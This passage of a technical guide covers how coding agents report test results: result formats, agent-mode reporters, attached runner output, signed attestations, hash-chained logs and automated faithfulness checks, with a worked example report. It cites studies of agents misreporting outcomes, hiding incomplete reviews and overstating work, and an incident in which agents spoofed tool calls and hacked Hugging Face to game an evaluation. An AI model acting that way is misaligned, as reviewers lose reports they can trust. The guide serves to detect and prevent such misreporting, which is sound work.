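    {"name": "test_export_pdf", "status": "other", "rawStatus": "xfailed"},
    {"name": "test_semicolon_file", "status": "passed", "rawStatus": "xpassed"}
  ]
}}
```

In CTRF, every test has one of five statuses: passed, failed, skipped, pending or other. The optional `rawStatus` field can hold the runner's own term, and this sample uses it to preserve the expected failure and the unexpected pass. A different converter could omit the field or record expected failures as "skipped". Two CTRF files from the same run can therefore have different counts, so a reader needs to know which tool wrote each file.

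The format has fields for retries and flaky tests, but none for deselected tests. Its environment details include a build number and an application version. The 2024 version has no field for a commit, though a tool could record the commit in the free-form `extra` field.

The **Test Anything Protocol (TAP)** uses plain text with one line per test. Before or after these lines comes the plan, which gives the number of tests. A shortened version of run 3 would be:

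```
TAP version 13
1..374
ok 1 - test_convert[EUR]
ok 2 - test_refund_rounding # SKIP unconditional skip
not ok 3 - test_export_pdf # TODO not written yet, issue 305
ok 4 - test_semicolon_file # TODO fails to load, issue 188
```

Unlike pytest's XML, TAP can represent an unexpected pass, as an `ok` line with a TODO directive. Its plan can also show that a run stopped early. If the runner prints `1..374` before it starts and the output ends after test 129, the reader can see that 245 results are missing. This doesn't work if the runner calculates the plan from the tests that finished.

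However, the plan doesn't always count individual tests. Vitest's documentation shows the same two tests in two TAP layouts. The flat layout begins with the plan `1..2`. The nested layout begins with `1..1` because its top level contains one file, and the plan for the two tests appears further down.

**pytest-json-report**, a plugin that projects install separately, uses pytest's own categories. Its file contains the exit code, a summary, the collected tests and the results:

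```json
{
  "exitcode": 0,
  "summary": {"passed": 345, "skipped": 22, "xfailed": 6,
              "xpassed": 1, "total": 374},
  "collectors": [
    {"nodeid": "tests/test_export.py", "outcome": "passed", "result": [
      {"nodeid": "tests/test_export.py::test_export_large",
       "type": "Function", "deselected": true}]}
  ],
  "tests": [
    {"nodeid": "tests/test_import.py::test_semicolon_file",
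     "outcome": "xpassed"}
  ]
}
```

The list of collected tests includes the 38 deselected ones and marks them, so a reader can identify all 67 tests. Services built for JUnit XML can't read this file, but a project can write both formats, since the plugin and the `--junitxml` option work in the same run.

The table compares the formats when a tool fills in their standard fields. The JUnit column describes pytest's version, without added properties.

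| Category | JUnit XML from pytest | CTRF (2024) | TAP | pytest-json-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected total | No | No separate field | No, only planned tests | By counting the collected tests |
| Deselected | No | No | No | Yes, by name |
| Skipped with reason | Yes | Yes, if the tool adds a message | Yes, if the tool adds a reason | Yes |
| Expected failure | As a skip with its own type | Only in `rawStatus` | `not ok` with `TODO` | `xfailed` |
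| Unexpected pass | As an ordinary pass | Only in `rawStatus` | `ok` with `TODO` | `xpassed` |
| Retries | No | Yes | No | No separate field |
| Code version | No | Build number, but no commit | No | No separate field |

For Python projects, pytest-json-report is the best of the four formats for finding tests that had any result other than a plain pass. But even its file covers only one run, and readers cannot place it in a run history without a code version.

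### What 50 testing tools show on screen

People often read the runner's screen output instead of a file, and many tools leave out part of the results there as well. *Exploring the Output of Software Testing Tools through a Visual Comparative Analysis* (Lit, Maocheia-Ricci and Driscoll, 2026) compared 44 command-line and 6 graphical outputs.

The researchers started from Wikipedia's list of unit testing frameworks and tried 159 tools for C, .NET, JavaScript and Python. They excluded tools that were obsolete, required payment, didn't work on current systems or took more than ten minutes to get running. For the rest, they wrote a small calculator whose `subtract` function wrongly added its inputs. They ran two tests that passed and two that failed, took screenshots, reduced these to diagrams and labeled the parts.

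Of the 50 outputs, only 30 (26 command-line and 4 graphical) showed the status of every executed test. With the other 20, a reader can't confirm from the screen that a particular test ran and passed. For example, AceUnit, a tool for C, listed only the failures. The share that shows every test's status may be lower in everyday use, because Lit and colleagues turned on detailed output where they could.

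Summaries were more common than full lists. Lit and colleagues classed the summaries of 27 command-line tools as basic (such as a row of colored punctuation marks) and those of 17 as complex (such as a table of passed and failed tests). The two groups account for all 44 tools, although the paper also describes one tool, Rexo, as having no overall summary.

Of the command-line tools, 15 used no color, 4 used only red, 13 used red and green, and 12 used three or more colors. Red always meant failure and green always meant success, so tools with two colors or fewer had no separate color for a skip or an expected failure. Many color-blind readers also have trouble telling red from green.

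The study shows that many tools omit passing tests, but its trial suites contained no skipped tests, expected failures, retries or filters, so it does not show how the tools would present the 67 tests from run 3. Most of the command-line tools were for C and none were for Java, so the proportions may differ for the languages a particular agent uses.

### Output shortened for coding agents

Language models process text in tokens, which average about four characters each, and users usually pay per token. Test output also stays in the agent's context, so the model processes it again on later turns. Vitest, Bun and testthat print less when they detect an agent, and other runners have similar modes.

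Vitest (2026) introduced its agent reporter with version 4.1 in March 2026. The release notes for Jest 30.3.0 also list lower token use with language models. For PHP, PAO shortens the output of PHPUnit and other runners, and the Laravel framework includes it in new applications by default.

| Tool | Skipped tests in agent mode | Closing counts |
|---|---|---|
| Vitest | Hidden | Hidden |
| Bun | Hidden | Kept |
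| testthat | Printed as they occur | Kept, unless there are too many failures |
| PAO | Counted | Kept |

Vitest's reporter can give the agent the same output when every test is skipped as when every test passes, because there are no failures to print in either case.

testthat preserves the most detail about skips. As testthat's *R/reporter-llm.R* shows, its agent reporter gives the location and message of each skip and problem, and ends with a line such as:

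```
[ FAIL 0 | WARN 0 | SKIP 22 | PASS 345 ]
```

The numbers in this line count individual checks, which testthat calls expectations, so a test with five successful checks adds five to the pass count. When the number of failures reaches a set limit, the reporter ignores all later results and leaves out the closing line. An agent that has broken a large part of the project then doesn't learn how many checks passed or failed in total.

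These modes usually depend on environment variables. For example, testthat checks for `AGENT`, `CLAUDECODE`, `GEMINI_CLI` or `CURSOR_AGENT`. A developer who types the same command gets the normal output and may wrongly assume that the agent also saw a total or a list of skips.

### Tokens saved and counts lost

Packagist's *nunomaduro / pao* reports that, for a suite of 1,002 tests, PAO reduces PHPUnit's normal output from about 402 tokens to 21. This saves 95% of the tokens in a single run's output, or $0.19 over 100 runs at $5 per million tokens. These are the project's own estimates, based on four characters per token, and they don't include later turns or discounts for stored context.

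PAO achieves this without removing the total. Its output for the example is:

```json
{"result": "passed", "tests": 1002, "passed": 1002, "duration_ms": 321}
```

Nearly all the saving comes from removing rows of progress dots. PHPUnit's closing line, "OK (1002 tests, 1002 assertions)", takes about 8 tokens by the same estimate. For run 3, pytest's counts of passed, skipped, deselected and marked tests take about 15 tokens. At the same price, 100 such lines cost less than one cent, so there is little reason to drop them.

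Listing skipped tests by name costs more than giving only counts. Each test's name and reason take about 20 tokens, so listing all 67 takes about 1,300. Over 100 runs, that costs roughly $0.67 before counting later turns, which is more than PAO saves in its example. But an agent doesn't need the full list after every edit, so it can run the tests with counts alone while it works and save the names to a file in the final run.

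Cypress, which makes a tool for testing websites, cut the tokens in its test output by about 75% with two existing options, a reporter that prints dots and a setting for quieter output. The Jest settings in *your test output is burning tokens* reduced the output by 96% and kept the counts.

Savings on one command can also overstate the effect on the whole bill. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports a controlled experiment in which selectively shortening tool output saved 5.5% of the credits that GitHub charges for AI use. The experiment covered output from all kinds of tools, so the saving from test output alone was probably smaller.

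General-purpose output shorteners are riskier than modes built into the runner, because they have to infer from the text which lines matter. RTK (Rust Token Killer) shortens the output of many commands before an agent reads it. In a bug report reproduced by Good First Issue, a user chained a style check, pytest, Vitest and a quality check in one command. RTK cut the output off 13% of the way through the pytest tests and dropped 1,379 lines. These included pytest's line "251 passed, 18 skipped" and the whole Vitest run of 277 passes, so the agent couldn't have reported the 18 skips.

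A shortener can also lose information by relying on runner data that leaves out some tests. PyPI's *agent-output* describes a pytest plugin that turns off the normal terminal output, collects pytest's test reports and prints a summary as one line of JSON. pytest creates no test report for a deselected test, so a summary built only from these reports would omit deselected tests, as JUnit XML does, and give 374 as the total for run 3.

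Short terminal output and a complete file are compatible. Vitest accepts several reporters at once, so an agent can run:

```
npx vitest run --reporter=minimal --reporter=json
```

The terminal then shows only failures, while the JSON file has separate counts for all tests, passes, failures, pending tests and planned tests marked `todo`. In pytest, `-q --junitxml=run-3.xml` shortens the terminal output but keeps the final counts, and it saves the name of every test that has a result in the XML file.

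## Attaching the test runner's output in place of a prose claim

Under the fourth reporting convention, the agent attaches what the test runner printed or saved instead of describing the results in prose. This avoids gaps that depend on what the agent happened to read and how it described it. A results file has gaps too, but they depend on the format, so they are much the same after every run.

### Where the prose goes wrong

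Yang and colleagues took their reports from *SWE-chat*, a growing collection of real coding-agent sessions by open-source developers. They drew 500 sessions at random and selected one report from each of the 467 that had any. They excluded 16 reports as out of scope and another 16 whose scope they couldn't settle, leaving 435. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that led up to it, and another verified the labels. They didn't label a claim unfaithful just because there was no test.

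By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 of them had three or more. The reports cover all kinds of programming work, so the share that misdescribe tests must be lower.

Yang and colleagues classified agents' errors using a different sample of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 21 of these (6.2%), including the "All clean" claim based on filtered Biome output, the agent had misreported the outcome of a check. In 235 (69.3%), the agent had overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes after checks that had passed. In one case, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test that used a mock client, a stand-in for the program it normally connects to. The agent told the user that the plugin should "start normally", but the plugin hung on the next attempt.

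In another 12 claims, the agent credited real work or a real result to the wrong version. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered an older commit.

These shares cover only errors that users noticed. Omissions about tests are probably underrepresented, because an unmentioned skip, unlike a plugin that hangs, rarely causes a symptom that a user would complain about. The errors users did catch took a median of three further messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time to sort out, with averages of 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

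Smyth and colleagues measured omissions directly. Their file-review benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. The files fit into each model's context, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review, so an honest account was always possible. A file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%):

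| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| It didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read from every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

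Neither more thorough work nor recent training seems to solve the problem. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which the main agent starts to share the work. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete still didn't disclose the gap. OpenAI had trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks, but its later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The team chose demanding tasks because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates may well be higher than in everyday work.

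Outright claims about tests that never ran appear to be less common. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, 14 combinations of model and agent software attempted six small tasks three times each, for 18 runs per combination. The study counts these claims together with destructive commands the agent doesn't mention and edits it barely describes. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 runs and Claude Code in 2, and most combinations never did. Because the count doesn't separate the three behaviors, it shows only that Gemini CLI made false claims about unrun tests in at most 5 of its 18 runs.

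If agents mostly stretch or shorten real results and seldom invent them, then asking them to copy the result should help.

### Holloran's rule for agents

Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, describes adopting such a rule after five months of running a group of coding agents. Two of the agents had made the same change on the same day, restructuring a GitHub Actions workflow file to save CI time. Both reported clean style checks and passing tests, but both pull requests failed in CI within minutes. Renaming a job had broken unit tests that read the workflow file and checked its job names. When Holloran asked the first agent how it had verified the tests, it said it had read only the end of the output.

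Most of the other false reports came from agents that had read their results correctly but had run the wrong checks. Holloran lists five ways in which local results differed from CI:

- In two projects, CI ran `lint:ci`, a check for duplicated and overly complex code, while the agents ran only the ordinary `lint`. In one batch of work, 2 of 7 pull requests failed for this reason.
- In another project, CI checked the data types in every file. Vitest removes type annotations without checking them, so an agent that reported a green suite had missed a test mock of the wrong type.
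- A production build moved files around and broke an import that worked in development and in Vitest. Only the deploy preview, which runs a real build, caught the error.
- A fresh copy of a project failed its Vitest tests until someone ran a setup command. Several agents lost time rediscovering this, although here the local result was falsely red, not falsely green.
- The agents' machine had version 24 of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, but the project specified version 26. All 3,933 tests passed locally, and one of them failed twice in CI. The test involved a cookie that should expire at once, but the simulated browser kept it if the test read it within the same millisecond. Only the newer version of Node was fast enough for that.

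Holloran responded with two rules. Agents now have to run the commands that CI runs, starting with a clean installation of the project's packages. If they rename or remove a CI job, they must also search the tests for its name. And instead of writing "tests pass", they have to paste the runner's own summary line, as in this example from a recent report:

```
Tests  3933 passed (3933)
```

According to Holloran, an agent has to find the actual end of the run to copy the test runner's final line, and a person can compare that line with the CI log in five seconds. Holloran doesn't expect this to stop an agent from lying, and describes the failures as lossy summaries, not deception.

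The line is a good defense against careless summaries, but it wouldn't have exposed most of the five differences. In the Node case, an agent could have truthfully pasted this line while CI was failing. The style, type and build errors didn't involve a failing test, so the rule about running CI's commands matters more for them.

The line also might not have helped the agent that read only the tail, because test runners normally print their counts near the end. Holloran doesn't explain what that agent saw there. Another command may have printed its own output after the tests. In projects that use Vitest's agent reporter, the agent has to select a different reporter to get the line.

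A correct result can become outdated. One of Holloran's pull requests passed CI at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 without a new commit. CI ran `npm audit`, which compares the project's packages with a live list of known security problems, and someone had published a new entry between the two runs. The program that coordinates the agents now checks CI again just before it requests a review.

Holloran's post includes no failure rates from before and after the rules, so the evidence that they work is one developer's experience. But pasting a line takes so little effort that this evidence seems enough reason to try it.

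### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

A project can ask for more than a pasted line. The table lists five kinds of evidence, roughly in order of strength.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted summary line | A loose phrase that hides skips and filters | The agent quotes an old run, quotes half the line or makes it up |
| Full log of the run | Selective quoting from that run | The agent attaches the wrong run or edits the log |
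| Results file from the agent's machine | Mistakes in copying or reading text | The file is out of date, or the agent has edited it |
| Results file from CI | Effects of the agent's machine and uncommitted edits | The commit itself contains skips or weakened tests |
| Signed attestation from CI | Later changes to the results, or doubt about who issued them | The signed results are incomplete or misleading |

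For run 3 of the 412-test example, the quoted line would be much better than "all tests pass" because it includes the 22 skipped and 38 deselected tests. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about the Biome case, where quoting the tool's line next to "All clean" would have exposed the gap. The agent should quote the whole line, since "345 passed" is also an accurate quotation from run 3 but omits the skipped and deselected tests.

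A full log adds the collected total, the error messages and, with `-ra`, the reasons for skips. The agent should let the shell save it:

```
set -o pipefail
pytest -m "not slow" -ra 2>&1 | tee run-3.log
```

The `tee` command displays the output and writes it to a file, so the agent doesn't have to copy anything. Attached logs can be long, and they can contain passwords or customer data. Once somebody has removed these, a reader can't be sure that nothing else is missing.

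A results file is better than a log for automated checks because a program can read it without interpreting text. But pytest's XML leaves out deselected tests, which the log at least counts. Attaching both takes little more effort than attaching one.

**A file that the agent can write is weaker evidence than one produced outside its control.** An agent can write a quoted line itself, and it can edit a log such as `run-3.log` or a local results file such as `results.xml` with the same tools it uses to edit code. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluating AI agents, acknowledges that its own report files have the same problem, because they are unsigned and anyone who handles them can edit them. Its developers plan to add signatures.

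Agents sometimes tamper with such records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. This case was extreme, and in everyday work an agent is more likely to attach the file from an earlier run by mistake. A file from outside the agent's control protects against both tampering and this mistake.

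CI provides such a file. It tests the commit on its own machine, so leftover data and uncommitted edits can't affect the result. But it will still skip the refund test because of the skip marker, and the commit can also change `conftest.py`, whose code can alter the outcomes pytest reports.

In many projects, the agent can edit the workflow file that sets what CI runs, as Holloran's two agents did for a good reason. Keeping the test commands in a shared workflow that a pull request to the project can't change helps protect against this. GitHub's *artifact attestations* recommends this arrangement for builds because it isolates the build from the workflow that calls it. A pull request could still stop calling the shared workflow, so whoever checks the result also has to check which workflow produced it.

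### What a signature adds

An attestation is a signed statement about something that has already happened. A common format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording how people and programs produce a piece of software. The type definition for in-toto's test-result statement has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a link, and the names of passed, warned and failed tests. A statement about the code in run 3 could look like this, shortened to one passed test:

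```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "shop", "digest": {"gitCommit": "9f2c41..."}}],
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [{"name": "ci.yml"}],
    "passedTests": ["tests/test_currency.py::test_convert[EUR]"],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The digest identifies the exact commit, which would have prevented the mistake about the "healthy" production service. But these three lists have no natural place for a skipped or deselected test. The statement could list all 345 tests that plainly passed, carry a valid signature, and still leave out the other 67.

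*Agentic process evidence* (2026) concludes that a valid signature establishes who produced a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact. A project that wants signed test reports must therefore still decide what the reports have to contain.

GitHub can also attest a file that CI produced, creating build provenance that links the file to the workflow run it came from (GitHub, *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations*, 2025). If CI attests `results.xml`, a reader can verify that nobody has replaced or edited the file since.

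However, the reader has to check for the right kind of attestation. GitHub's verification command used to succeed if a file had any attestation, such as a list of the software's components. It now checks for build provenance by default. A project that signs in-toto test results would need to request that type explicitly.

The attestation also has to come from a trustworthy source. GitHub says its attestations alone meet Build Level 2 of SLSA, a set of security levels for building software, and can reach Level 3 with a shared workflow that isolates the build. These levels concern how CI ran the job, so a suite with 600 skipped tests can still meet them.

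### Protecting the record of local runs

CI has no record of runs 1 and 2, so the run history is strong evidence only if the agent cannot rewrite it.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines this property, which it calls agent nonrepudiation. Someone first decides which actions need a record, for example every tool call. For each of these actions, the log must contain an entry that ties together three things:

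- the identity of the agent that performed the action,
- the inputs and outputs at the time, and
- the position of the action in the session.

If anyone, including the agent or the person operating it, later changes or denies any of these entries, a verifier must be able to reject the altered entry and locate it. The guarantee covers what happened at the time and doesn't require a repeated run to give the same result, so it suits flaky tests.

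One way to achieve this is a hash chain. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different value. Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

```
h1 = H(run 1)
h2 = H(h1, run 2)
h3 = H(h2, run 3)
```

If someone deletes run 1 or changes "3 failed" to "0 failed", `h1` changes, and so do `h2` and `h3`. A person or agent that controls the whole log could recalculate all three. As soon as each run ends, its hash therefore has to go somewhere the agent can't write.

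A hash chain can't reveal a run that never entered the log. To prevent this, every command has to pass through a component that records it before the agent sees the result. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* lists a sandbox with this kind of monitor among its alternatives.

*Soei* (2026) proposes a hash-chained log for coding agents, with a separate layer that distinguishes an agent's claim of completion from proof. Its developers ran a prototype on 45 real sessions with 20,577 tool executions. Linking such a log to the finished change is less developed. According to *Agentic process evidence*, TRACE, a draft format for records of agent runs, includes a hash of the tool transcript but doesn't tie it to the commit the session produced. in-toto can already record that a named step produced a named file, but not that particular agent sessions affected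 a particular commit.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that even a signed log comes from the software whose integrity is in question. If someone has secretly swapped the model or modified the host machine, the log can have a valid signature and still be wrong. The paper proposes using hardware evidence that the operator can't rewrite.

This is far more than a reviewer needs for most pull requests. Running the tests again in CI takes less work than proving that the agent's last run was genuine. But a rerun can't recover the history of failures, so a protected log of runs is more useful than a signature on run 3 alone.

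### When an agent misreads the output

Attached output helps only if the reader interprets it correctly, and the reader may be another agent. Gao tested how well two models interpret receipts, which are records of what happened when a check ran. Each model handled 16 checks under four conditions, with the receipt complete or missing and the text of the bug report present or withheld, producing 128 outputs in total.

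Of these outputs, 122 included a verdict on the check, and every verdict was correct. But 16 of the outputs misstated facts, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the evidence supported. Only 95 of the 128 outputs (74%) had both the facts and the scope right.

In Run 3, an agent that reads the summary line can correctly conclude that the run was green and still make either mistake. It can write that 374 tests passed, which is false, or that refunds now work, which goes beyond what the run tested. An evaluation that scored only the verdict would miss both mistakes.

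A model can also make the opposite error and decline to decide when it has the facts it needs. In one condition of an earlier experiment by Gao, the model Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses. It gave the right verdict in 32 of those 40 and wrongly declined to decide in the other eight.

In a later comparison, 4 of 16 outputs contradicted the receipt of a check that had just run. Automatic feedback about these contradictions reduced their number, but it didn't improve the answers overall compared with an ordinary second review, as both methods met the full standard in 6 of 16 cases. All these samples are small, and the 128 outputs aren't independent because they come from only 16 checks. Still, they show that attaching a receipt doesn't guarantee an accurate sentence about it.

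Some errors go unnoticed even when everyone reads the attached test output correctly. One of Gao's tasks concerned a Django object that passes text on to an output stream. Its `flush` method was supposed to flush the underlying stream, pushing out any text still waiting there. Qwen3-Coder instead made every write flush the stream and left the `flush` method itself ineffective. The official test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote again, and then checked whether the underlying stream had been flushed at any point. It passed because the writes had flushed the stream, and a signed results file from CI would have contained the same pass. The change also caused an error with output objects that can't flush, which had worked before.

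### Comparing the summary with the records automatically

A program can also check an agent's prose against its records before anyone reads either. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the records of the work that preceded it, picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the records, and returns a judgment with a reason and the relevant excerpts. Its instructions follow the error types from the 339 challenged claims, such as misreported results and evidence from the wrong version.

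For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports. The claim counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
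| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1, unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method found. F1 combines the two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. It makes both methods look better at finding unfaithful claims than they are, because the many faithful claims are easier to recognize.

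In one report, the agent described a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. Unlike the simple request, FaithDetector detected the difference.

In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json` because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward. The file hadn't existed before, and the installation had succeeded in the same folder. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file. An agent that tried to avoid such flags would spend time confirming things that nobody doubts.

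FaithDetector raised 42 false alarms in 409 reports, or about one for every ten reports. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only directs a reviewer to a sentence and the matching record, but it would be a nuisance if every alarm blocked a merge. The detector also missed 63 unfaithful claims, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that a report is faithful. Yang and colleagues also recommend using it to support review, and warn that training agents against an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it. They created the error categories, the labels and the detector themselves, so it may score somewhat lower on reports that other people have annotated.

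FaithDetector also starts from the claims in a report, which limits its ability to detect omissions. For example, "The final run ended with exit code 0" is a faithful claim about run 3, but it doesn't cover runs 1 and 2, so FaithDetector has nothing to check about them.

For test results, a much simpler program with no language model can cover this gap. If every summary must state the command, the code version, the number of runs and the count in each category, a script can check those fields against the run history and the results file. It can reject a summary that omits a field and flag one that reports "1 run" when the history contains three. It will raise few false alarms as long as the summary and the file count the same things. It can't judge whether the agent's reason for a skip is true, so a reviewer still has to read that part.

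## A complete test report worked through

The report below covers the 412-test task and adds a baseline run on the commit the agent started from. The commit identifiers and the running time are fictional.

```
Verdict    Not ready. test_refund_rounding fails on this change and is now skipped.
Count      345 of 412 tests passed. 0 failed, 0 errors, 0 not reached.
Baseline   412 tests at 3b8e10, 0 added, 0 removed, 412 now.
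CI only    48 tests in integration/, not run here.
```

Status changed since 3b8e10: 2
  tests/test_billing.py::test_refund_rounding   passed, now skipped (marker by agent)
    Failed in runs 1 and 2: assert 999 == 1000. Cause not found.
  tests/test_import.py::test_semicolon_file     expected failure, now passes
    load_rows returns no rows, so the test checks nothing. #188 is not fixed.
Other tests not executed: 59
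  38 deselected by -m "not slow"; 16 skipped, no test database; 5 skipped, Windows only
Other expected failures: 6, all from before this change
  3 currencies, #212; 2 export, #305; tests/test_orders.py::test_cancel_twice, no reason

Runs of pytest -m "not slow" (run 2: only the three tests that failed in run 1)
  base  3b8e10  exit 0  346 passed, 21 skipped, 38 deselected, 7 xfailed
  1     71c5d2  exit 1  3 failed, 343 passed, 21 skipped, 38 deselected, 6 xfailed, 1 xpassed
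  2     71c5d2  exit 1  1 failed, 2 passed
  3     9f2c41  exit 0  counts quoted below
Flaky      test_send_queue and test_cache_expiry: failed in run 1, passed in runs 2 and 3

pytest     "345 passed, 22 skipped, 38 deselected, 6 xfailed, 1 xpassed in 48.20s"
Results    run-3.json, attached, lists all 412 tests by name
```

### The order of the lines

The verdict comes first, for readers who stop after one line. It states the most serious problem instead of describing the last run, which was green. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* likewise recommends that an agent's final message "lead with the outcome" and then give the supporting detail.

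The next three lines show how much testing the verdict rests on, with the zeros written out.

The two tests whose status changed come next, before the other 65 that did not plainly pass. No test appears under two headings, and the groups add up to 412 (345 + 2 + 59 + 6).

The run history is lower down because most readers will need it only to check the verdict or look into the flaky tests. The quoted line and the results file come last, for anyone who doubts the lines above them.

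A script can produce most of this report from the runner's files and the command log. The agent writes only the verdict and the explanations, such as "Cause not found", and the report could mark those lines as the agent's own. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling paid work between agents, labels every piece of evidence by its source. In its example, an agent fixes a bug and reports "Issue resolved, no breaking changes". The tests pass, but the package list shows that the agent added a package without permission. *RAILS* gives the package list and the signed CI log more weight than the agent's statement.

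Some teams may want another line stating which existing tests exercise the changed code and whether the agent updated them. Milanese and colleagues suggest that agents report this. If `test_refund_rounding` is the only test that calls `refund_cents`, none of the 345 passing tests checks that function.

For the agent's closing message, three lines can carry the main facts:

```
Not ready: test_refund_rounding fails on this change (999, not 1000), and I skipped it.
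345 of 412 tests passed, 60 did not run, 6 failed as expected, 1 passed unexpectedly (#188 not fixed).
Last run green on 9f2c41 after two red runs; 2 flaky tests. Full report: test-report.txt
```

This version omits the baseline, the reasons for the older skips, and the 48 tests that run only in CI, so it needs the link to the full report.

### Checks for a script

The simplest check a script can run is that the categories add up to the collected total:

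```python
PARTS = ["passed", "failed", "errors", "skipped", "deselected",
         "xfailed", "xpassed", "not_reached"]

def check_total(report):
    total = report.get("collected")
    parts = [report.get(name) for name in PARTS]
    if total is None or None in parts:
        return "unknown"
    return "pass" if total == sum(parts) else "fail"
```

The script has to return "unknown" for missing fields. If it read them as zero, the summary "all tests pass" would get through this check, because its total and the sum of its parts would both be 0. pytest leaves empty categories out of its closing line, so whatever converts its output into a report has to confirm that the run finished and then write the zeros explicitly.

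The second check compares the reported skips with the diff. Every skip marker added in the diff needs an entry in the list of changed tests, and every newly skipped test needs either a marker in the diff or another stated cause, such as a stopped database. In the example, the diff adds one marker and the list has one new skip.

Statements are worth comparing with the diff even when a program wrote them. *VeeReview* (2026) audited its own tool's explanations of agents' pull requests. Of 77 statements that no test had been added, 21 conflicted with a simple check for test files in the diff. The script can also look for modified tests that no longer contain an assertion, a lightweight check that Milanese and colleagues recommend.

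A third check is that the last run's code version matches the submitted change, and a fourth is that the number of runs matches the command log.

Finally, the old counts plus the listed changes should equal the new counts. The refund test moved from passed to skipped, and the semicolon test moved from expected failure to unexpected pass. Passes therefore go from 346 to 345, skips from 21 to 22, expected failures from 7 to 6, and unexpected passes from 0 to 1. If both results files are available, comparing the tests by name is safer than comparing counts.

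The table applies these checks to the full report, a summary containing only pytest's closing line, and the original "all tests pass".

| Check | Full report | Closing line only | "All tests pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories add up to the total | Pass | Unknown | Unknown |
| New skips match the diff | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| Last run tested the submitted code | Pass | Unknown | Unknown |
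| Number of runs matches the log | Pass | Unknown | Unknown |
| Old counts plus changes give new counts | Pass | Unknown | Unknown |

The original summary fails outright on only one check, where the diff contains evidence that the agent left out of the summary. The other four checks can't find an error because the summary contains nothing to compare. A project that blocked only on "fail" would therefore accept an equally vague summary from an agent that had deselected the refund test instead of skipping it.

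It seems better to send a report with missing fields back to the agent. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-generated code, uses the outcomes pass, fail and unknown, and tells reviewers that "UNKNOWN does not mean safe". For its most important checks, unknown counts as a failure until someone investigates by hand.

None of these checks can tell whether `load_rows` really returns no rows. That takes a reviewer or a detector such as FaithDetector.

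### An assurance report organized by requirement

A report can also start from what the software is supposed to do. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose that a human first approve a "Verification Contract", which lists the requirements and the evidence each one needs. An independent verifier agent then tests the program and writes an assurance report, which marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. The report also describes the evidence and its strength, and lists what the verifier couldn't test.

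Their sample report has three entries for a service that stores documents and takes payments:

- The requirement that users can read only their own documents is verified. The evidence includes mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in the program to see whether the tests notice. The tests caught all of them.
- The requirement that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction is violated. The entry includes the sequence that broke it: a payment, a timeout and a retry, after which the service had stored two transactions.
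- Simultaneous retries on several copies of the service are not verified, because the test environment has no such copies.

The sample report's verdict is "BLOCK", which is a recommendation to the human who makes the decision. The report has no overall score. Sion and April argue that nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number.

The test report shows that a refund test fails, but not whether the suite covers every rule about refunds. The assurance report addresses that question, but it might not mention two flaky tests or a new skip marker.

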